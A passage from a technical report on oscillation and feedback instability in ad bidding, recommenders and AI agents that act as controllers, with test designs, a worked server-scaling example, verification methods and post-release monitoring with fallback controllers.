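A test on 12 January 2025 applied the method to seven of the highest-spending ad sets in 5% of the platform's budget, with daily budgets from $111 to $800. Average pacing error was 0.165, compared with 0.373 for the older step-based system. The simulated spending curve for one ad set resembled its curve in the real auction, but the paper gives no numerical measure of the agreement.

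A one-day test on seven ad sets is weak evidence of a general improvement. The controllers also started from the last pre-test value of $\lambda$, so they skipped most of the start-up phase that later caused trouble for Snap's slow variant. The model assumes that spending responds almost immediately to $\lambda$ and always rises with it. In the live data, spending sometimes did not rise with $\lambda$ because traffic and competition changed at the same time.

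### What a steadier bid is worth

The bidding software that Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* is closer to a learned controller. It fits a curve to recent bids and spending, constrained so that spending never falls as the bid rises. It then uses the curve to choose the bid predicted to meet the next spending target.

They simulated 100 days of bidding with each of three methods, using price distributions fitted to TikTok's auctions.

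| Controller | Typical deviation of the bid from its mean | Cost per view above the best constant bid |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | 19% | 0.1% |
| PID | 29% | 3.2% |
| Gradient rule | 41% | 7.9% |

The simulation drew competing prices from the same distribution all day, so the best policy was a constant bid. Once a controller had found the right level, any further changes to its bid responded only to noise. On a real platform, some changes are useful because prices and traffic drift, so varying the bid could do less harm than the table suggests.

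They also ran the new controller for seven days on tens of thousands of live TikTok campaigns. It improved budget use and costs, but they published no figures for either, and nothing about how much the live bids swung.

### Bids that rose and collapsed

The strongest field evidence of sustained alternation is more than 20 years old and comes from bidding software that followed simple fixed rules. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) studied data from June 2002 to June 2003 on the 1,000 largest keyword markets at Overture, which sold search ads. The highest bidder got the top position and paid its own bid for each click.

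Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the bid reaches $0.61. The first advertiser can no longer profit from the top position, so it drops its bid to the $0.05 minimum and pays less for second place. Its rival then drops to $0.06, and they start outbidding each other again. Overture offered software that made these changes automatically. When two advertisers used it, their bids formed a sawtooth pattern, which Edelman and Ostrovsky found for most keywords and most of the year.

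The cycle came from positive feedback, not delay. Each bid provoked a higher one until one bidder reached its limit and bids collapsed. Damping either bidder would have slowed the climb without removing its cause, but a change in the auction rules could remove that cause. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimate that an auction designed to make truthful bidding the best strategy would have raised revenue from popular keywords by at least 7 per cent. Across all keywords, they estimate that the same auction would have brought in about a third less than actual revenue.

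In spring 2005, after Google and Yahoo had adopted different auction rules, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords about every seven minutes. Top ads kept their place for a median of 14 minutes on both sites, although one advertiser held the top position for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. Without access to the bids, they could not confirm that bidding cycles caused the changes. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* reports signs of rising and collapsing prices in detailed bidding records from two search engines. Its model allows such cycles both when winners pay their own bid and when they pay the next-highest one.

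Modern bidding software usually aims for a target return on spending. In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) model bidders that raise their bid multiplier when returns exceed the target and lower it when returns fall short. In their model, two bidders always settle, though where they settle can depend on where they started, while three bidders can fall into a limit cycle.

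An advertiser might never notice that its bids keep rising and falling, because the campaign still meets its target on average. If $m$ is the multiplier and $U$ is the value gained beyond what the target requires, the update rule is $dm/dt = U$. The average of $U$ over a period $T$ is therefore $(m(T)-m(0))/T$, which approaches zero as $T$ grows if the multiplier stays bounded.

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that similar bidders can behave chaotically. Two bidders and two items are enough if the bidders adjust in large enough steps, so the guarantee for two bidders depends on smooth, continuous adjustment. Both results come from models with fixed item values, and neither shows how often real auctions cycle.

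### Facebook's work on preference amplification

Published work on recommenders has concentrated on positive feedback. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models a user whose liking for a kind of content grows slightly when the system recommends it. The recommender learns from the user's reactions and recommends more of that content.

In the model, the user's estimated preferences provably grow at every step and never reach a stable point. If the items' features are uncorrelated, each item's score also keeps its sign. The score keeps rising for items the user initially likes and keeps falling for items the user initially dislikes, so scores cannot oscillate under this condition. Slower learning reduced the amplification in simulations, but the proof holds at any learning rate, so slower updates delay the growth without reversing it.

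Facebook then tested a remedy on its live video recommender. A classifier identified users when more than 25 per cent of the videos they were shown over a week contained borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. The system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a similar group. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

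This experiment is evidence that the remedy worked, but it did not measure amplification, because cutting a video's score by nine-tenths would reduce its exposure whether or not the user's taste had been growing. A permanent version would need a rule for ending the treatment. If the system ended it as soon as the weekly share fell below 25 per cent, the content could return, push the share back above the threshold and start the treatment again. Separate thresholds for starting and ending it would make this switching less frequent.

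### Does popularity keep concentrating?

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates repeated rounds of recommendation on two real datasets. Each user's consumption became less diverse from round to round. Concentration across all users also rose, but by less each round, which suggests that it levels off. The curves are averages over several recommender algorithms, so swings in individual algorithms could average out if they happened at different times.

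A live test at a news publisher found a change in the other direction. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) compared an existing system that gave heavy weight to an article's popularity with a new one that added personal recommendations. With personalisation, the average popularity of the articles readers clicked, measured day by day, was more than 44 per cent lower, and the share of popular items fell by just over 4 per cent.

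These results are compatible because personalisation can reduce concentration when it replaces a list of the most-read articles, and a closed loop can still increase concentration later as it learns from its own recommendations. The news test compared two systems over a limited period and did not follow a loop through years of retraining, so it is good evidence that personalised recommendation does not always favour popular items, but weak evidence about long-run lock-in.

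### A language model that resets a recommender

In September 2026, Meta reported live tests in which an unnamed language model repeatedly adjusted a recommender (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *CORAL*). Every three days, the model reviewed recent results and its last three decisions, along with their estimated effects, and proposed new settings. On a video service, these settings determined how many candidate videos each of several sources could contribute. Other software kept each change within limits and the total within a fixed budget.

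The first proposal slightly increased watch time but did not significantly change the number of viewing sessions. In the second round the model moved more of the budget between sources and, in the researchers' words, "overcorrected"; neither measure changed significantly. After several more cycles the model reached an allocation that raised viewing sessions by 0.16 per cent and watch time by 0.15 per cent in a test with millions of users.

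Three reported rounds are too few to identify the dynamics, although one overcorrection followed by an improvement is consistent with a damped loop. Azhar and colleagues do not publish the allocation in each cycle, so readers cannot tell whether the model reversed its earlier changes or found a different allocation. The budget limit would not reveal or prevent a swing, because the total is the same if two sources split the budget 60 to 40 in one cycle and 40 to 60 in the next.

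The three-day schedule keeps the delay short because the model receives data on some of the effect of each setting before choosing the next. But a week does not divide evenly into three-day cycles, so a difference between one cycle and the next can come from a weekend rather than a decision. An agent that relied on comparing cycles would then adjust its settings in response to the calendar. A randomised comparison group avoids this because both groups have the same weekend, and Meta used one where it was available.

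The system also ran on a second service, where it chose how much computing power to spend on different groups of users. It first cut costs for some groups, then extended the change to others, which increased the savings by 44 per cent without a significant change in engagement. The reported changes went in one direction, with no sign of alternation.

### Why alternation could go unreported

None of these studies documents a deployed recommender that alternately promoted and dropped the same items, or a model that swung back and forth across retrainings. Research on recommenders describes amplification and lock-in far more often than oscillation. Much of that research uses models and simulations, so it does not establish how often these effects occur on working platforms.

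The measures platforms publish would often miss alternating exposure. A test that reports total watch time over three weeks can give the same result whether a creator receives steady exposure or twice as much every other day and none in between. Snap's engineers found their limit cycle because they recorded $\lambda$ throughout the day, and they published its volatility. Chen and colleagues calculated a similar measure for their simulation but did not report it for the live test on TikTok.

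Records of individual items also need careful interpretation, because a news article that rises and then disappears may simply be old. Some alternation may be deliberate. De Pasquale and colleagues distinguish fairness in every recommendation from fairness over a longer period, and a platform could meet the longer-term standard by promoting two creators on alternate days.

Platforms could recognise swings between retrainings more easily if they compared each new model with the previous two. In the clinic example with a response of −0.8, successive forecasts were 0, 10, 2 and 8.4 minutes. The fourth forecast differs from the third by 6.4 minutes but from the second by only 1.6. A recommender would show the same pattern if each new version's rankings repeatedly resembled those from two versions earlier more than those from the version just before. A company could check this from saved models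 without publishing any user's data.

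## How to test an agent before it runs a loop

Before release, testers can look for the faults described in earlier sections by running the agent in a simulated or isolated loop and changing one condition at a time. A single run or an average score would miss many of these faults.

| Test | Hold fixed | Measure | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant input | Target, demand and delay, without noise | Size and period of any swing that continues | Limit cycle or chattering |
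| Pure noise | Average demand | Spread of the error, compared with no action | Chasing noise |
| Sudden change of target or demand | Conditions after the change | Overshoot, settling time, reversals | Too much gain, too little damping |
| Rising delay | Size of the change | Delay at which swings stop shrinking | Small margin of stability |
| Approach from above and below | Final conditions | Gap between the resting points | Path dependence |
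| Identical runs | Everything, including the start | Spread between runs | Run-to-run variation |
| Many copies | Settings of each copy | Swings in the shared quantity as copies are added | Excessive combined gain, shared errors |

The constant-input test should include starts on and off target, because a loop with a deadband can appear steady until something disturbs it. Each test should also run longer than the agent's training runs. In *React to Surprises* (2025), some networks with memory learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart but became unstable when they ran for longer than they had in training.

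An agent that never acts would pass the pure-noise test. Testers should add a second run in which demand drifts slowly, because real processes often drift, as Macgregor pointed out in his objection to the funnel experiment. For agents that order stock one day at a time, Zhao and colleagues use the correlation between each order and the previous day's demand. If demand is independent from day to day, a positive correlation means the agent is reacting to noise. The measure does not suit a loop that carries stock over, because replacing yesterday's sales is sensible there.

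*EnterpriseBench* (2026) offers a useful design for testing the sudden change. In its beer game, demand jumps from 100 to 400 units while fixed equations run the other three firms, so their policies stay the same whichever agent is tested. *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (2026) scores a controller's response by its overshoot, its final error and the time it takes to get halfway to the target. Counting reversals is also useful, because two responses with the same overshoot can differ in how often they swing back.

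A few identical runs are not enough to find rare failures. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, ten runs have a 35 per cent chance of missing the failure, and thirty runs, the number Long and colleagues used, have a 4 per cent chance.

### A worked example with servers

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent manages a website that normally needs 100 servers. Every minute it reads how many servers the site is short and orders a change. Each change shows up in the readings three minutes later. This is a delay of two steps, because a change that shows up in the next reading counts as no delay. The arithmetic allows fractions of a server.

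*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites a review of 60 studies of machine-learned scaling that names two kinds of delay, slow actuation and late measurements, as the main unsolved problems.

The testers first estimate the agent's gain by showing it five sizes of shortage in random order, four times each. A negative shortage is a surplus.

| Shortage shown | −20 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
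| Average change ordered | −12.1 | −6.1 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 11.7 |

Both rows average zero, so the regression slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared shortages:

$$\hat k = \frac{\sum e\,a}{\sum e^2} = \frac{600}{1000} = 0.60 .$$

The agent's individual answers vary by about 1 server around this line, which gives a 95 per cent margin of about 0.03. The stability limit for this delay, 0.618, falls within that margin, so the testers have to run the loop to find out whether it is stable.

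They choose the shortages at random because records from a running loop can mislead. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) explains that feedback correlates a system's inputs and outputs through noise, so their effects are hard to separate. According to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), direct methods can be biased without a correct model of the noise. Logged decisions are still useful, and Jiang and colleagues used them for the beer game. But a regression on them needs the exact readings the agent saw.

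Next, demand jumps so that the site needs 120 servers. The agent sees a shortage of 20 for three minutes and orders 12 servers each time, 36 in all. Without the random part of the agent's answers, the shortage each minute is 20, 20, 20, 8, −4, −16, −20.8, −18.4, −8.8, 3.7, 14.7, 20. The loop is stable, but the swings take about 80 minutes to shrink by half.

The testers put three simple controllers through the same tests. The first never acts. The second is a threshold rule that adds or removes six servers when the error exceeds 10. The third is a conventional controller that takes the shortage, subtracts the servers already starting up, and orders half of what remains. The testers also try software that halves or quarters the agent's orders. In the noise test, demand varies with a standard deviation of 3 servers.

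| Controller | Largest surplus after the jump | Minutes until error stays within 5 | Standard deviation under noise | Delay at which swings persist (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | Never | 3.0 | – |
| Threshold rule | 4 | 5 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Conventional | 0 | 4 | 3.5 | None |
| Agent | 20.8 | Nearly 3 hours | 12.9 | 4 |
| Agent, orders halved | 5.2 | 9 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Agent, orders quartered | 0 | 8 | 3.2 | 11 |

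Under noise, the unmodified agent produces four times as much error as taking no action would, and one extra minute of delay makes it unstable. Cutting each of its orders to a quarter of the size solves both problems. But the conventional controller still settles in half the time, so the agent needs some other advantage to justify its use, such as being able to read about an upcoming sale and add servers before it starts.

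The threshold rule does worst in the test for path dependence. When the site needs 100 servers, the rule ends with 104 if it started with 80, and with 96 if it started with 120. Over ten runs from each starting point, the agent with quartered orders ends with an average of 100.2 and 100.0 servers, respectively. That difference is well within the variation between its runs.

In identical runs with constant demand, small differences between the agent's answers produce a standard deviation of 6.1 servers across runs. Cutting each order to a quarter of its size lowers the standard deviation to 0.6.

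Finally, the testers let several copies of the corrected agent order servers for the same pool. Each copy responds to the whole shortage, so their gains add up. Four copies have a combined gain of 0.6, which brings back the slow swings, and a fifth makes the loop unstable.

### Tuning the simple controllers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a baseline an experimental control and says it needs at least as much tuning as the new method. Pagadala (2026), in *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, followed this advice after an early phase with a poorly tuned baseline. The task was to control the firing rate of 64 simulated neurons with light, without knowing how sensitive they were. A tuned proportional-integral controller beat a neural-network predictor whenever sensitivity was at least 0.7 times normal. At 1.4 times normal, the controller's error was 1.5 Hz and the network's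 was 4.5 Hz. The network overtook the controller once it received a running estimate of the sensitivity, but this advantage almost disappeared when the neurons were very noisy.

Simple rules can also do well in harder tasks. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test of 28 kinds of driving events in which a rule-based planner succeeded in 81 per cent of cases and the best of 20 learned policies in 62 per cent.

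For servers, the obvious threshold rule is the autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across machines. *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* (Kubernetes, 2025) gives the formula, which multiplies the number of running copies of a program by the ratio of measured to target load. With 50 copies at 90 per cent load and a target of 75, the formula gives 60 copies. By default, the autoscaler makes no change if the ratio is within 10 per cent of 1, and before removing copies it uses the highest recommendation from the past five minutes. The document calls the 10 per cent tolerance a form of hysteresis, but it is a deadband in the sense used here.

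Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, tested learned agents against this autoscaler and KEDA, another standard tool, on two real clusters. The workload came from recorded Microsoft Azure traffic. Churn is the total number of copies added and removed over 1,000 one-minute steps.

| Controller | Average copies | Churn | Steps with average response within 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
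| Kubernetes autoscaler, 50% target | 1.5 | 97 | 43.5% |
| Simpler learned agent | 1.3 | 52 | 49.6% |
| Full learned agent | 11.7 | 929 | 98.8% |
| KEDA | 47–48 | 2,230–2,325 | 100% |

The controllers with the lowest churn were steady because they ran too few copies and left users waiting. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that churn alone is not a reliable sign of stability. The full agent set the Kubernetes autoscaler's target load, and it chose 30 per cent at most steps. An ordinary autoscaler with its target fixed at 30 per cent would therefore have been the most informative baseline, but the main comparison does not include one.

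Add-ons to an agent can also affect test results. In *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments*, Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026) combined a learned agent with a filter that smooths its changes, and counted 2,488 scaling events and 1,246 restarts. Testers would have to give the threshold rule the same filter to isolate the effect of the learning.

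### Why replay misses feedback

In a replay test, the agent receives recorded readings and testers compare its choices with the recorded ones. The next reading comes from the recording regardless of what the agent chose, so there is no closed loop. Suppose the server team replays the jump in demand from a day when the conventional controller was running. The recorded shortages are 20, 20, 20, 10, 5 and 2.5. The agent again orders 36 servers in the first three minutes, but the surplus of 16 they would cause never appears in the readings.

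Replay can therefore measure an agent's gain but not the swings that the gain produces. It can also make the worse version of an agent look better. When Pagadala trained the neural network for 10,000 rounds instead of 900, the network predicted separate test data more accurately, but its control error at normal sensitivity rose from 1.3 to 1.9 Hz.

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in driving when they repeatedly updated a learned planner, PlanTF, with new data. In replay, the final version stayed closer to human drivers' routes than the original in 6 of 12 runs. When the simulated car followed the planner's own plans, the final version scored below the original in all 12. The closed-loop scores came from 56 scenarios of 20 seconds each, and some of the individual drops were within the margin of error.

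Replay is still an easy way to screen out weak candidates. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a composite replay score and closed-loop results. Some methods ranked differently in the two tests, however. Very cautious ones ranked high in replay but lost points in the closed loop for driving too slowly. *WorkIng* (2026) points out that replay cannot show this trade-off between caution and progress, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

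### Proofs for small systems

A test covers only the conditions that someone tried, whereas a proof can cover every state in a region. One kind of proof uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and lower after every step. A system with such a function cannot have a limit cycle, because a cycle would have to return to an earlier, higher value. For the one-variable loop without delay, the squared error $V = e^2$ works at any gain between 0 and 2:

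$$V_{n+1} = (1-k)^2\,V_n .$$

If the loop has a delay, the function also has to include corrections that have not yet taken effect. After the jump in demand, even a stable server controller leaves the shortage at 20 for three minutes, so the squared error alone does not fall at every step.

For a neural controller, researchers often train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function. A verification program then checks that the value falls at every point in the region. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a standard solver. The systems are still small:

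- *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to certify a controller that levitates an iron ball, a system with three state variables.
- In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), dReal failed to finish within an hour on two of four trials with an inverted pendulum. The paper's own method verified the pendulum in every trial.
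- *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a drone that moves in two dimensions. A small network stands in for the drone's equations of motion, so a proof applies to that approximation.
- *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) certifies a path-tracking controller and leaves systems with more dimensions to future work.

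Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible initial states and calculates, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could reach. If that set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for the period covered. The set usually also includes states the system can't reach, so if it contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a new method on 12 benchmark problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. The method solved ten, and no competing tool solved more than eight. It certified six of the eight problems in which the safety claim was true, failing on a 12-variable drone and a 4-variable spacecraft. In the other four problems the claim was false, so the task was only to calculate the reachable states. Fifty steps would also be too few for the server agent, whose swings take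 about 80 minutes to shrink by half.

None of these methods yet covers a large language model. Akinwande and colleagues say that current solvers cannot handle even the network sizes that autonomous machines need, and a language model has billions of parameters. Its state includes a long, changing prompt, it usually samples its words randomly, and it may act on people or markets for which nobody has exact equations. Engineers can leave the model out of the proof if they verify the conventional controller below it for every sequence of settings the guardrail allows.

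### Automated search for failures

Search only requires running the agent, so it also works for language models. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes falsification, in which a program measures how far each run stays from breaking a rule and changes the inputs to shrink that margin. A negative margin means the program has found a violation. For the server agent, the rule might be that no swing exceeds 5 servers half an hour after a jump in demand. The program would vary the size and timing of the jump and the delay before new servers start.

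*Gimitest* (2026) lists this kind of search among its techniques for testing reinforcement-learning agents. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An hour-long run with one decision a minute takes 60 calls to a language model, so 1,000 scenarios take 60,000. For reinforcement-learning agents, *DreamTest* (2026) reduces the number of full simulations by training a model on records of the agent's training to predict which scenarios will fail. Only the scenarios most likely to fail then go to the full simulator.

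A failing scenario gives engineers a specific problem to fix, but finding none is only weak evidence that the agent won't fail. If the agent's answers are partly random, testers should run each failing scenario several times to see whether the failure was due to chance.

### Monitoring after release

The simplest alarm counts reversals, but it should ignore small ones. The unmodified server agent would reverse about 12 times an hour. An agent reacting to noise can reverse at half of all steps, or 30 times an hour, with changes too small to matter. The team could count only switches from adding at least 5 servers to removing at least 5. The counting period has to span several swings, so it should be at least half an hour for a ten-minute swing. Snap's fluctuation factor and the smoothness score for robots can supplement the count. As the churn figures show, the monitor should also track the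 error.

Software for language-model agents already checks for repetition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that reports a loop when an agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments twice within a set number of steps. This rule suits an agent with a task to finish, but not a controller. It would raise a false alarm when a good controller repeats the order "keep 100 servers" for hours, and it would miss a controller that oscillates by slightly different amounts each time, such as adding 12 servers and then removing 11. Grouping changes into large increases, large decreases and small changes would let a monitor detect this oscillation.

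*The cognitive companion* (2026) describes other checks. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, stops a task after 25 steps by default. OpenHands, another framework, checks for five patterns that suggest an agent is stuck. SpecRA applies a Fourier transform to the agent's text to find repeating patterns. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that an agent can run forever if none of its limits on turns, time, retries or spending covers the loop it is in. A controller is supposed to keep running, so these limits should apply to each decision rather than to the whole run.

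### Handing over to a simple controller

When an alarm goes off, a simple controller can take over, which engineers call a simplex architecture. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), the backup has to start before the system becomes unsafe. The backup also has to count the servers already starting up, or it would order them again.

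Control can also oscillate between the agent and the backup. Suppose the monitor takes 20 minutes to detect the agent's swings and the backup settles the site in 5. If the agent then regains control at once, the two alternate every 25 minutes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends a minimum dwell time so that the system is stable before control returns. Waiting an hour would make each switch safer, but if the agent still has the same fault, they would still alternate, every 80 minutes. After a second handover, the backup should keep control until a person has found the cause.

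A model update can change the model's gain even if the surrounding software stays the same, so the team should repeat the tests after each update.

### An order for applying the remedies

| Order | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed limits on the range and size of changes | Experiment, mostly simulated: budget caps in the beer game and trading halts |
| 2 | Recent and pending actions in the agent's readings | Theory and engineering practice; Long and colleagues found little benefit for language models |
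| 3 | Smaller corrections, matched to the delay | Theory, and Snap's live test on ads that had already settled |
| 4 | A deadband, or separate thresholds for on and off | Engineering practice |
| 5 | A filter on the readings | Theory; in Snap's test it made a loop with too much gain worse |
| 6 | An alarm and a backup controller with a minimum wait | Engineering practice and switching theory |

The team should set fixed limits first, because they work before anyone has measured the agent's gain. It should then make the agent's corrections smaller before trying a deadband, which does not cure excessive gain, or a filter, which adds delay. Each step changes the loop, so the team should repeat the sudden-change and rising-delay tests every time. If the agent still does no better than the tuned conventional controller, that controller should run the loop, and the agent can at most set the controller's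 target.
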